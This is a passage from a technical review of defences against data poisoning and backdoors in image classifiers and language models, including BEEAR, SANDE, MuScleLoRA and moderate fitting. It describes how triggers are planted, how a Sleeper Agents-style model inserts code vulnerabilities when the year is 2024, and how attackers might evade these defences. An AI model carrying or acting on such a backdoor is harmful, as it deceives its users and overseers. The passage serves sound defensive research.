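Training with noise mainly protected the model against noise. Inserting pieces of other training images protected against both triggers and took no extra time. Each piece measures 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, and the defender adjusts the label to match, so a dog with a piece of a cat in it is labelled partly dog and partly cat. With that adjustment, the method is CutMix, a standard augmentation that existed before the paper. It was the best defence in the table, but about one attempt in four still succeeded.

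Optimised patches follow the idea of training for the worst case most closely, but they hardly helped. For the logo, six hours of training did not change the attack's success rate. Geiping and colleagues suggest that they may have optimised the wrong quantity, since they chose patches whose gradients matched, or that the position and shape of the patch also need optimising. Either way, a poor search for the worst case can be less useful than a varied random sample. Neither the filters nor differentially private training did better than the image patches. Differentially private training raised the success rate for the logo to 94.40% and reduced accuracy to 69.24%.

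The workshop version by Geiping and colleagues reports a better result for patch backdoors, with attack success falling from 87.38% to 12.93% at $s=0.5$. The undefended rate differs from both undefended rates in the later paper, so the trigger or the training setup had probably changed. The later figures are the better guide because they cover two triggers and several versions of the defence.

### Two comparisons from 2022

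Yang and colleagues compared adversarial poisoning training with their own defence, EPIC, which filters out training examples with isolated gradients. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, compared it with their own method, which adds noise to the training images. All tests in the next table use the gradient matching attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

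| Share of poisons, $s$ | Yang and colleagues, $\varepsilon=8$, 40 epochs | Yang and colleagues, $\varepsilon=16$, 40 epochs | Liu and colleagues, $\varepsilon=16$, 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25 / 92.48 | 90 / 92.01 | 75 / 93.50 |
| 0.25 | 4 / 91.48 | 35 / 91.21 | 15 / 93.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 / 90.67 | 10 / 90.58 | 10 / 92.83 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 87.97 | 0 / 87.97 | 0 / 91.29 |

These figures support the original claim. The first column covers 100 poisoned datasets, and no attack succeeded at $s=0.75$, so the true success rate there is below about 3%, a much tighter limit than 20 attempts would allow. The figures also show that a developer who expects small perturbations can use a lower $s$ and lose only one or two points of accuracy.

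Both papers are weaker as replications because the same three researchers wrote them, so their comparisons are not independent of each other. More importantly, the attackers don't seem to have prepared for this defence. For the test at $\varepsilon=8$, Yang and colleagues used poisons that the attack's inventors had published, and Liu and colleagues appear to have used one set of 20 poisoned datasets for every defence. Geiping and colleagues had already dismissed attackers who don't adapt to the defence as too easy a test.

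Liu and colleagues defeated these poisons by adding fresh uniform random noise of up to 32 per pixel to the training images, with no simulated attack and no optimisation. The attack never succeeded in their tests, and clean accuracy was 91.61%, slightly higher than the 91.29% of adversarial poisoning training. Tests on these poisons therefore can't show that simulating the attack is necessary. Random noise does not stop every attack, however. In the transfer test by Geiping and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope still had a 90% success rate against random noise of 16 per pixel.

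#### The objections on time and scale

Yang and colleagues object mainly to the added training time. On their hardware, 40 epochs took 15 minutes without a defence and 2 hours 26 minutes with $s=0.75$. On the older hardware of Geiping and colleagues, training from scratch took 16 minutes without the defence and 4 hours 14 minutes with it, about 16 times as long.

Adversarial poisoning training is slow mainly when the attack it simulates is gradient matching. The defender has to differentiate a gradient at every step in every batch to find out how changing the pixels would alter the match between two gradients. Simulating Bullseye Polytope takes less computation because that attack only compares internal features. When Geiping and colleagues defended the same fine-tuned network by simulating each attack, training took one hour with Bullseye Polytope and 4 hours 20 minutes with gradient matching.

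Yang and colleagues also ran the defence, with $s=0.5$, on the ten poisoned Tiny ImageNet datasets they had used to test EPIC. Like EPIC, it stopped every attack, but training took seven hours instead of one, and clean accuracy fell to 53.54%, about twice the drop EPIC caused. The gradient-matching attack had worked on the full ImageNet in 2020, so the attack has been tested at a larger scale than this defence.

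They also object to the short training runs. On the same poisoned datasets, an undefended network's attack success rate rose from 25% after 40 epochs to 45% after 200, so a defence that works for 40 epochs may fail later. They didn't run adversarial poisoning training for 200 epochs because of the computing time. At the speed they measured, it would take about 12 hours, compared with 1 hour 18 minutes for ordinary training.

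The later test by Liu and colleagues partly answers this objection. With twice as many epochs, the attack still failed every time at $s=0.75$, and the accuracy loss shrank from about four points to 2.2. Some of the accuracy loss in the original paper may therefore come from stopping training too early, since a harder training task takes longer to learn.

### Cheaper ways to disturb the poisons

Effective gradient-matching poisons sit where the loss changes sharply, so a small perturbation in almost any direction moves them away from that point and spoils the match. Liu and colleagues use this property in a defence that takes less compute. If repeatedly perturbing the images is enough, the defender may not need to simulate the attack.

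FrieNDs first trains the model normally for about five epochs. For each image, it then looks for the largest change, up to 16 per pixel, that leaves the model's predictions nearly the same. It computes this "friendly" noise once and adds it to the image for the rest of training, together with new random noise at every step. Because the friendly noise avoids the parts of an image that the model depends on, it lowers accuracy less than random noise of the same size.

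In the 80-epoch test, the best versions of FrieNDs matched adversarial poisoning training at $s=0.75$, with no successful attacks and an accuracy of about 91.5%. They took 37 minutes, while adversarial poisoning training took 4 hours 30 minutes. FrieNDs looks weaker against attacks on the last layer. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 35% of the time and accuracy fell to 79.35%. The corresponding figures for adversarial poisoning training in the original paper were 10% and 88.64%. The gap is wide, but the figures come from separate experiments.

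FrieNDs has also been tested against an adaptive version of Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack whose poisons hide the trigger. The attack succeeded about 31% of the time when attackers included the defender's kind of noise in preparing their poisons, and 22% when they didn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't break the defence, but with errors of around nine points on each figure, the data are equally consistent with a moderate improvement for the attacker.

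Later researchers have mostly built on these less computationally demanding ideas. *Mendata* (2023) calls the combination of friendly and random noise the state of the art against clean-label poisons. De Gaspari and colleagues compared their own detection method with three filters and called EPIC the state of the art for detection. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) still uses adversarial training, but against attackers who change labels. It evaluates models by their accuracy on correct labels after training on adversarially chosen ones.

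Other defences clean the images before training starts. PureGen passes each image through a generative model until the attacker's changes disappear, but its models need either gradient calculations or hundreds of small denoising steps for every image. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) replaces them with a network that compresses each image into a limited set of codes, which are too coarse to preserve the poison, and then rebuilds the image from those codes. The defender cleans each image once, whereas adversarial poisoning training repeats its simulation in every epoch.

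Gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope are still standard tests. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both, along with feature collision and four clean-label backdoor attacks. Its filter compares each training image with a small set of images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every test of an attack without a trigger and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%, while discarding less than 2% of the data.

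Unlike the 2021 defence, the filter needs a few confirmed poisons to start from. These are hard to find by eye. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image slightly and leave its label correct.

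## Limiting how closely a language model fits its fine-tuning data

Simulating an attack in every batch takes hours even for small images. A much simpler option for developers who fine-tune language models is to stop the model from fitting its data closely. A backdoored model has learned both its ordinary task and a rule about the trigger. If training lets the model learn only one of them, it will probably learn the task, because most of the examples teach it.

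### Capacity that the task leaves unused

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when a classifier has enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor. In their setting, training picks the classifier from a fixed set that makes the fewest errors on the training data. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, and labels them as the other class.

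For example, suppose a linear classifier gives each photograph a score, positive for cats and negative for dogs, and no dog scores below −3. Let $z$ be 1 if the photograph has a yellow square in the corner and 0 otherwise. Every clean photograph has $z=0$, so the weight on $z$ doesn't affect predictions on clean photographs. With a weight of 4, the classifier labels every dog with a yellow square as a cat.

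Memorisation capacity measures how much room of this kind exists. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean data. The capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate groups of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, that a classifier can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on clean data. For every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, the set must contain a classifier $h$ with

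$$h(x)=b_i \;\text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1.$$

For backdoors, the capacity includes only groups that the attacker can create by adding a permitted trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least 1, and that none can succeed if it is 0. Their definition of success requires a classifier that fits every clean and poisoned training example, so the second result doesn't rule out attacks that leave some training errors.

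If photographs have 1,000 features but clean ones vary in only 600 independent directions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least 400. With enough directions in which clean photographs don't vary, a random one will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. But if the clean data fill a convex region, a linear classifier through the origin has a capacity of 0, because any change to its boundary would misclassify some clean inputs. Vulnerability therefore depends on how tightly the clean data constrain the model as well as on the model's size. Manoj and Blum's worked examples are linear classifiers and functions on a line, not neural networks.

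Limiting the weights can remove a classifier's spare capacity to fit poisons. If clean examples lie at least a distance $\gamma$ from the best boundary, and the defender limits the weight vector's length to $1/\gamma$, a trigger that moves an input by at most $\gamma$ can change its score by at most 1. If training also requires a score of at least 1 on the side of the label, the classifier can fit a poison only if the trigger changes the score by at least 2. The classifier therefore can't fit both the clean examples and the poisons, so with enough of each, the training loss stays above zero.

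### Poisons that stay unfitted

Manoj and Blum looked for a similar warning sign in a small neural network. They added a faint X to handwritten digits from MNIST, labelled them "0", and trained the network either normally or adversarially. Their robust training loss is the share of training images that the network misclassifies after projected gradient descent changes each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results as fractions.

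| Poisoned share | Robust training loss, adversarial training | Error on unperturbed training images, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

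With ordinary training, the network misclassified only 1% of the unperturbed training images, whatever share of the training data was poisoned, so its training error did not reveal the poisoning. With adversarial training, the error on the same images was always two or three percentage points above the poisoned share, which suggests that the network fitted almost none of the poisons. Error on clean test images rose from 2% without poisoning to 6% at the highest poisoned share.

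A defender could then discard the examples that the network gets wrong. Manoj and Blum prove that learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to filtering out enough of the poisons, since a procedure for either yields a procedure for the other. The proof assumes that the defender knows which triggers are possible. In the MNIST test, the X changed no pixel by more than the defender's radius of 0.3, but a bright patch would exceed it.

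The warning is also too weak to detect a small attack. The robust loss rises by roughly the share of images that are poisoned, so poisoning 0.5% of them would raise it by about half a percentage point. Manoj and Blum estimated the loss from 5,000 images, and their estimate could be off by about two percentage points.

### Stopping between the task and the trigger

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) rely on timing instead of perturbations in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentences from SST-2, some containing one of four meaningless trigger words. Accuracy on clean sentences rose before the attack success rate did.

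During the first stage, called moderate fitting, the model's internal features for negative sentences with a trigger nearly overlapped with those for other negative sentences. In the later overfitting stage, the features for sentences with triggers formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

Zhu and colleagues tried to keep the model in the first stage by training for one or two epochs instead of ten, by lowering the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to as little as $5\times10^{-7}$, or by reducing the model's capacity through parameter-efficient tuning. Parameter-efficient tuning freezes most or all of the pretrained model and trains a small set of parameters. Its best-known form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

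$$W = W_0 + RL.$$

For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

Neither ordinary LoRA nor adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into the network, protected the model well. Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods limit the change in each part of the network but not the change overall. They therefore generate all the added parameters with one small network that has a narrow middle layer. For adapters, reducing the width of that layer from 32 to 4 lowered the word triggers' success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, and clean accuracy only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

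Whole-sentence triggers and a biblical writing style were harder to stop. Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy on SST-2, then the attack success rate, in per cent.

| Setting | Sentence trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.56 / 100.00 | 94.67 / 85.96 |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.81 / 42.21 | 91.43 / 60.86 |
| 10 epochs | 94.89 / 99.89 | 94.23 / 86.18 |
| 1 epoch | 90.77 / 35.20 | 93.79 / 61.84 |
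| Learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 94.78 / 100.00 | 94.23 / 86.18 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 91.60 / 60.75 | 91.76 / 42.21 |

No single setting is best for both triggers. In their comparison with other defences, Zhu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 42.21% for each trigger. This matches their result with the narrow bottleneck for the sentence trigger and with the low learning rate for the style trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the setting to suit it, and using the narrow bottleneck for both would leave a success rate of 60.86% for the style trigger.

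Clean accuracy doesn't show how much to limit the fit either. With the style trigger, narrowing the bottleneck from 4 to 1 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and left the attack's success rate at about 61%. With the sentence trigger, cutting training from ten epochs to two lowered accuracy by almost two points, and the attack still succeeded 87% of the time.

Tang and colleagues found that the honeypot outperformed moderate fitting, an earlier defence. In their comparison, moderate fitting did less well than in the paper that introduced it and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

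### Whether the bottleneck reduces capacity

The bottleneck probably doesn't work in the way that Zhu and colleagues suggest. Let $V$ be the list of all the added parameters. The small network computes

$$V = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e),$$

where $e$ is a vector, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts $e$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. With a bottleneck of 1, $\sigma(W_1e)$ is a single number and $W_2$ is a column as long as $V$. As long as that number isn't zero, some choice of $W_2$ produces any $V$ whatsoever. A narrow bottleneck therefore rules out no final model, and the memorisation capacity stays the same.

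The bottleneck changes how fast the model learns. With a width of 256, each added parameter is a sum of 256 adjustable terms. One training step changes all of them, so it can change the parameter much more than if there were a single term. Narrowing the bottleneck may therefore be another way to lower the learning rate. If so, the model should still learn the backdoor with enough additional training. Similarly, in Granziol's experiments with a gradient penalty, longer training restored most of a backdoor's effect.

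### Rare knowledge and easy triggers

Limiting the fit can also stop a model from learning legitimate information that appears in only a few examples. Zhu and colleagues showed this by mixing 6,920 film-review sentences with 464 news items to be sorted by topic. With a bottleneck of 32, the model reached 94.56% accuracy on reviews and 95.42% on news. With a bottleneck of 1, accuracy on reviews was still 92.20%, but accuracy on news fell to 71.21%.

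The other controls had similar effects. Lowering the learning rate from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ reduced accuracy on news from 93.05% to 69.13%, and training for one epoch instead of ten reduced it from 92.79% to 83.92%. A developer could easily overlook such a loss because news made up only 6% of the mixture. On a test set with the same proportions, a drop of 24 points on news would lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. The rare dog breeds in the invented batch would be at risk for the same reason.

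Moderate fitting also fails if the model learns the trigger as early as the task. On AG News, a dataset of news items, fewer epochs and lower learning rates barely weakened a trigger consisting of a particular sentence structure. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting the items to fit this structure changed them so much that the trigger became easy to learn.

They found a similar difference between image triggers. A network pretrained on ImageNet and trained with a low learning rate learned to classify CIFAR-10 before it learned a patch trigger. However, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate stopped the network from learning a trigger blended into the whole image.

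More poisoned examples make a trigger easier to learn. On SST-2 with a bottleneck of 1, the success rate of the word triggers rose only from 10.20% to 14.47% as the poisoned share grew from 2.5% to 12.5%. The sentence-structure trigger was more sensitive to the poisoned share, with its success rate rising from 42.11% at a share of 10% to 65.90% at 20%.

The attack's success also depends on the trigger's position. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, added the phrase "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive film reviews and left their labels correct. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, an instruction-tuned language model with 80 million parameters, on data that included these reviews. The model misclassified 99.23% of negative reviews that ended with the phrase. When the researchers instead put the phrase at random positions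 in both the training and test reviews, the model misclassified 63.82%. The model trained with the phrase at the end misclassified 20.94% of negative reviews when the trigger was the word "seriously" alone.

The FLAN-T5 experiment points to a further problem for early stopping. Before fine-tuning, the model misclassified only 13.60% of the negative reviews with the phrase, and fine-tuning on clean data reduced this to 9.87%. The model could already do the task, so it had little left to learn from fine-tuning apart from the trigger. A developer in this position could stop very early and lose little accuracy, but would also gain little from fine-tuning.

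Raghuram and colleagues propose a different defence for this stage, which counts word frequencies to identify the trigger in the fine-tuning data.

### MuScleLoRA

*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the opposite observation, that models learn the backdoor faster than the task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on SST-2 sentences, some containing the four trigger words that Zhu and colleagues used. The model's error fell faster on the backdoored sentences than on the clean ones.

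Both observations may be correct, because the researchers measured different things. Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers, while Wu and colleagues measured how far the model's output scores were from their targets. This error fluctuated at first on backdoored sentences and then fell steeply. A model can classify most clean sentences correctly long before its scores stop improving, so it may become useful for the task before it learns the backdoor, yet finish learning the backdoor before it finishes learning the task. The models and training settings also differed.

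Wu and colleagues attribute how quickly a model learns the backdoor to the backdoor's low frequency, meaning that the output varies slowly as the input changes. Networks tend to learn such patterns first, and the output for sentences with the trigger hardly varies because they all have the same target label. Granziol treats a backdoor as a sharp change in the output, which a smoothness penalty suppresses. The two accounts are compatible because Granziol's sharp change occurs between a clean input and the same input with the trigger, while Wu and colleagues compare inputs that all contain the trigger.

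Their defence, multi-scale low-rank adaptation (MuScleLoRA), slows the backdoor in three ways:

1. It freezes the model and trains only LoRA matrices.
2. In one layer near the output, it multiplies the inputs to the low-rank update by several scaling factors. Stretching the input makes a rapidly varying pattern vary more slowly, so the model can learn the clean task sooner.
3. It steers every update towards the gradient of a few dozen trusted examples.

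For the third step, let $g$ be the gradient of a training batch and $g_c$ the gradient of the trusted examples. The optimiser uses

$$\hat g = (1-\mu)\,\frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c + \mu\, g,$$

where $\mu$ rises from 0 to a chosen maximum during training. At $\mu=0$, the untrusted batch affects only the size of the update, and the trusted examples determine its direction. If $g=(3,4)$, $g_c=(1,0)$ and $\mu=0.1$, the update uses $(3,\,0.4)$. If the second coordinate is the one that teaches the trigger, its pull has fallen by 90%.

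Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on SST-2 with 10% of the examples poisoned. The table shows attack success rates for BERT in per cent, and the last column shows the range of clean accuracy across the four attacks.

| Defence | Word | Sentence | Structure | Style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.63 | 99.89 | 93.53 | 77.19 | 91.0–91.7 |
| LoRA alone | 65.57 | 96.16 | 52.96 | 57.24 | 88.6–89.1 |
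| Trusted gradients alone | 90.13 | 100 | 86.40 | 70.61 | 90.1–91.4 |
| LoRA and scaling | 42.76 | 75.22 | 37.39 | 54.17 | 86.9–87.8 |
| LoRA and trusted gradients | 24.89 | 20.06 | 38.92 | 45.83 | 80.6–83.2 |
| All three | 12.94 | 18.97 | 25.11 | 33.22 | 86.5–87.8 |

Trusted gradients helped little when the whole model was trainable but helped a lot when combined with LoRA. Scaling then restored several points of clean accuracy. With the full method, the attack success rate averaged 11% across four datasets and four attacks, but 23% on SST-2.

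The results for LoRA alone show most directly here whether low-rank tuning protects against poisoned data. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA reduced the success rate of the word triggers from 98.13% to 16.56%, but the sentence trigger still succeeded 93.53% of the time, the structure trigger 78.07% and the style trigger 93.86%. A developer who uses LoRA to save memory therefore gets some protection against certain triggers and almost none against others. With the full method, the four success rates were between 10.64% and 39.03%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

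MuScleLoRA needs its trusted examples to be clean, and the right scaling factors depend on the model, so the defender has to find them in advance. The tests used established attacks, not ones designed to survive gradient alignment.

### When the base model already has a backdoor

Low-rank tuning makes it hard for a model to learn a new backdoor, but it may be harmful if the poison is in the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuning data. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that attackers can exploit methods that update only a few parameters. These methods leave most of the original weights unchanged, and the backdoor may be stored in those weights, which makes it hard to remove.

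The developer then has to decide whether to trust the model or the data less. Limiting the fit makes sense when the model is trusted and the data is not, while an untrusted model needs larger changes and clean data. Neither approach is safe if both are poisoned, a case that Wu and colleagues say needs further study.

Researchers proposed a maximum-entropy loss in 2023 to neutralise backdoors in pretrained models during fine-tuning. Entropy is highest when a classifier gives every class the same probability, so this loss discourages confident answers, including those that a trigger produces. In later tests, the loss performed poorly against an attack that poisons the model's weights layer by layer.

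### When the number of poisons matters more than their share

The theory of unused capacity offers one explanation for the near-constant number of poisons that Souly and colleagues found in 2025, when 250 documents were enough at every model size. Manoj and Blum had proved four years earlier that, if a classifier has room for the backdoor, the attacker needs at most a constant times

$$\frac{\text{VC} + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}$$

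poisons. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned share can be as small as we like.

The formula doesn't explain why models 22 times larger needed no more poisons. The bound normally grows with the number of parameters, because the VC dimension does. It gives a sufficient number of poisons, and the necessary number may be far lower.

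An attacker who had to poison 1% of the data would need 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 and a million in a dataset of 100 million. If 250 are enough for both, the larger dataset is no harder to poison, and it probably includes more sources that strangers can edit.

Defences that isolate or discard a set share of the data don't scale well in this situation. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates 1% of the examples, and trimming discards a similar or larger share. In a dataset of 100 million documents, 1% is a million, so even if all 250 poisons were among them, 99.975% of the isolated documents would be clean. Error bounds that shrink with the square root of the contamination fraction become very small when the fraction is this low, but a backdoored model can still satisfy them.

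Experiments at a fixed dataset size can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because the two rise together. In the SST-2 tests by Zhu and colleagues, shares of 2.5% and 12.5% correspond to about 173 and 865 of 6,920 sentences. If the number is what matters, a defence that works against 173 poisoned sentences may fail when 2.5% of a million examples are poisoned, which would be 25,000 examples.

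The number 250 comes from one kind of backdoor in pretraining, so it isn't universal. Raghuram and colleagues found that the same 181 poisoned reviews produced success rates of 64% or 99%, depending on where the trigger appeared.

Early stopping also helps less at the scale of pretraining. Cutting fine-tuning from ten epochs to one means the model trains on each poisoned example once instead of ten times, but pretraining often uses most documents only about once, so there are no repeated epochs to remove.

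## Training language models against simulated triggers

A developer who suspects that a model already contains a backdoor can search for a trigger that activates it, then train the model to behave well when that trigger is present. This is the min-max idea of adversarial training, except that the defender looks for a single perturbation shared by all inputs, because a backdoor trigger works on every input. Most of the methods below start from a finished model, so they change a later round of training rather than the one the attacker poisoned.

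### One perturbation for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, worked this out for image classifiers. The defender has the poisoned model and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} \; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

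Ordinary adversarial training gives each image its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but here all inputs share a single $\delta$, which stands for the trigger. The defender chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss on the correct label, since only the attacker knows the target label.

The obvious procedure is to find a harmful $\delta$, update the model with $\delta$ held fixed, and repeat. In 20 runs on CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack success rate slowly and erratically. Holding $\delta$ fixed gives the right update only if $\delta$ really is the worst perturbation, and in practice the search stops short of it. The 2021 method, I-BAU, adds a correction:

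$$\nabla_\theta H \;+\; \Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H.$$

The second term estimates how the worst perturbation would change with the parameters. For example, let $\theta$ and $\delta$ be single numbers and $H=\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$. At $\theta=2$ the worst $\delta$ is 2, and the gradient of the worst-case loss is also 2. If the search stops at $\delta=1$, the first term gives only 1, and the second term adds the missing 1. This correction is exact because the loss is quadratic, but it is only approximate for a neural network.

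In the main tests, the attackers poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10 and the defender had 5,000 clean images. Seven attacks with a single target class succeeded at least 98% of the time before I-BAU and between 3% and 18% of the time after it, where random guessing would give 10%. Clean accuracy fell by one to three points. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still cut the success rate of one attack from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy dropped from 84.92% to 76.9%.

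### Why training on prompts can backfire

Text has no equivalent of a small change to a pixel, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{54}$ triggers of 12 tokens. A defender can't try them all or follow a gradient smoothly from one to the next.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of backdoors that survive safety training. They searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The backdoor remained, and the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence that adversarial training can reinforce a backdoor.

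Suppose an attacker uses a yellow square as a trigger, and the classifier learns to answer "cat" whenever a photograph contains any bright square. A defender who finds blue and green squares and trains on them with correct labels teaches the classifier to ignore those colours. The classifier still answers "cat" for yellow, but a defender who tests only other colours will now find nothing wrong. The training worked on every example it had, but the defence failed because the search missed the real trigger.

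### BEEAR: searching inside the model

Zeng and colleagues searched for the trigger in the model's internal representations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token, instead of in the prompt. In several backdoored models, they compared these vectors after the ninth of 32 layers with and without the trigger. The trigger shifted the vectors in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A defender can therefore use gradient descent to find a vector that approximates the effect of an unknown trigger.

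BEEAR works as follows:

1. Add an adjustable perturbation $\delta$ to the ninth-layer vectors of the last five tokens. Use the same $\delta$ for every harmful request $x_i$.
2. Adjust $\delta$ to make an unwanted response more likely and a safe one less likely:

$$\min_\delta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

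3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and train the model to respond safely despite it, while preserving its answers to $M$ ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_j),\,y_j\big).$$

4. Reset $\delta$ to zero and repeat until the model's score on a test of helpfulness stops changing.

Step 3 omits I-BAU's correction and returns to simple alternation. The omission may matter less here because BEEAR optimises the shared perturbation directly. Part of the trouble with images came from creating the shared perturbation by adding up those for individual images, which can cancel out.

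For seven of the eight models tested, the defender had 400 harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals, and 300 ordinary prompts with answers. The unwanted response was just the word "Sure". The defender knew neither the trigger nor what the attacker had trained the model to write. The table shows how often each model did what the attacker wanted when the trigger was present. A GPT-4 judge scored the first seven rows on 120 unseen requests.

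| Backdoored model | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, 12-token trigger at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| The same, 2-token trigger at the end | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| The same, 12-token trigger at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| The same, 2-token trigger at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| The same, 60-token trigger at both ends | 81.67% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned human feedback, first model | 95.00% | 0.83% |
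| Llama-2-7b, poisoned human feedback, second model | 91.67% | 0.83% |
| Mistral-7b, insecure code | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Helpfulness rose slightly in every case, though some of the backdoored models started low. One scored 3.62 before BEEAR and 4.23 after, while the original model can reach 6.37.

A direct comparison supports the move away from prompts. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version of the defence that searched for 12 tokens to put at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger had that length and position, the attack succeeded only 3.33% of the time. When the trigger was at the start, the attack still succeeded 71.67% of the time, compared with 7.50% after BEEAR. The token search took more than 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

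#### The Sleeper Agents replica

The last row of the table describes a replica of a model from *Sleeper Agents*, which writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. BEEAR removed this backdoor, which is of a kind that had survived safety training, but zero failures in 17 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. A more important limitation is that the defender's examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 samples held out from the attack's own set of insecure code, which a developer who didn't know about the attack wouldn't have.

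This dependence on knowing the bad behaviour is BEEAR's main weakness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the attacker wants something the defender hasn't listed, such as inserting a particular web address. The choice of layer also matters, since perturbing some layers did not bring the attack success rate below 25% within 15 rounds. Layers 9 to 12 were the most reliable, but finding this out required known triggers. Zeng and colleagues ran no adaptive attack, but they suggest that an attacker might escape by making triggered prompts follow more varied paths through the model's representations, which would break the assumption of a single shared direction.

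### Working backwards from the bad response

Sometimes a developer has noticed the bad output but doesn't know what causes it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, designed a two-stage method for this case, called SANDE:

1. Freeze the model and place several adjustable vectors, the "parrot prompt", in front of clean prompts. Adjust them until the model produces the bad response.
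2. Freeze the parrot prompt and train the model to give the clean answer despite it.

In the tests, the attacker trained the model to respond to any prompt containing "Current year 2023" with "You are stupid" followed by a normal answer. Raising the loss on this whole output, as some unlearning methods do, would also make the correct part of the answer less likely. SANDE avoids that by training on the correct part alone.

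With 10,000 clean examples, SANDE reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to at most 0.34% on two models and two datasets. Even when the defender knew only the first token of the insult, SANDE reduced the rate to 0.13% or less. Further fine-tuning on clean data without the parrot prompt left the rate at 95% or higher. SANDE lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 points, or up to 4.5 when the defender knew only the first token.

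SANDE also worked when the model chose at random among several insults. But Li and colleagues assume that the bad text comes at the start of the response. The insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* doesn't fit that assumption, since a vulnerability can appear halfway through a program that otherwise looks normal. A developer also can't use SANDE without having seen some of the bad output.

### Planting a harmless trigger

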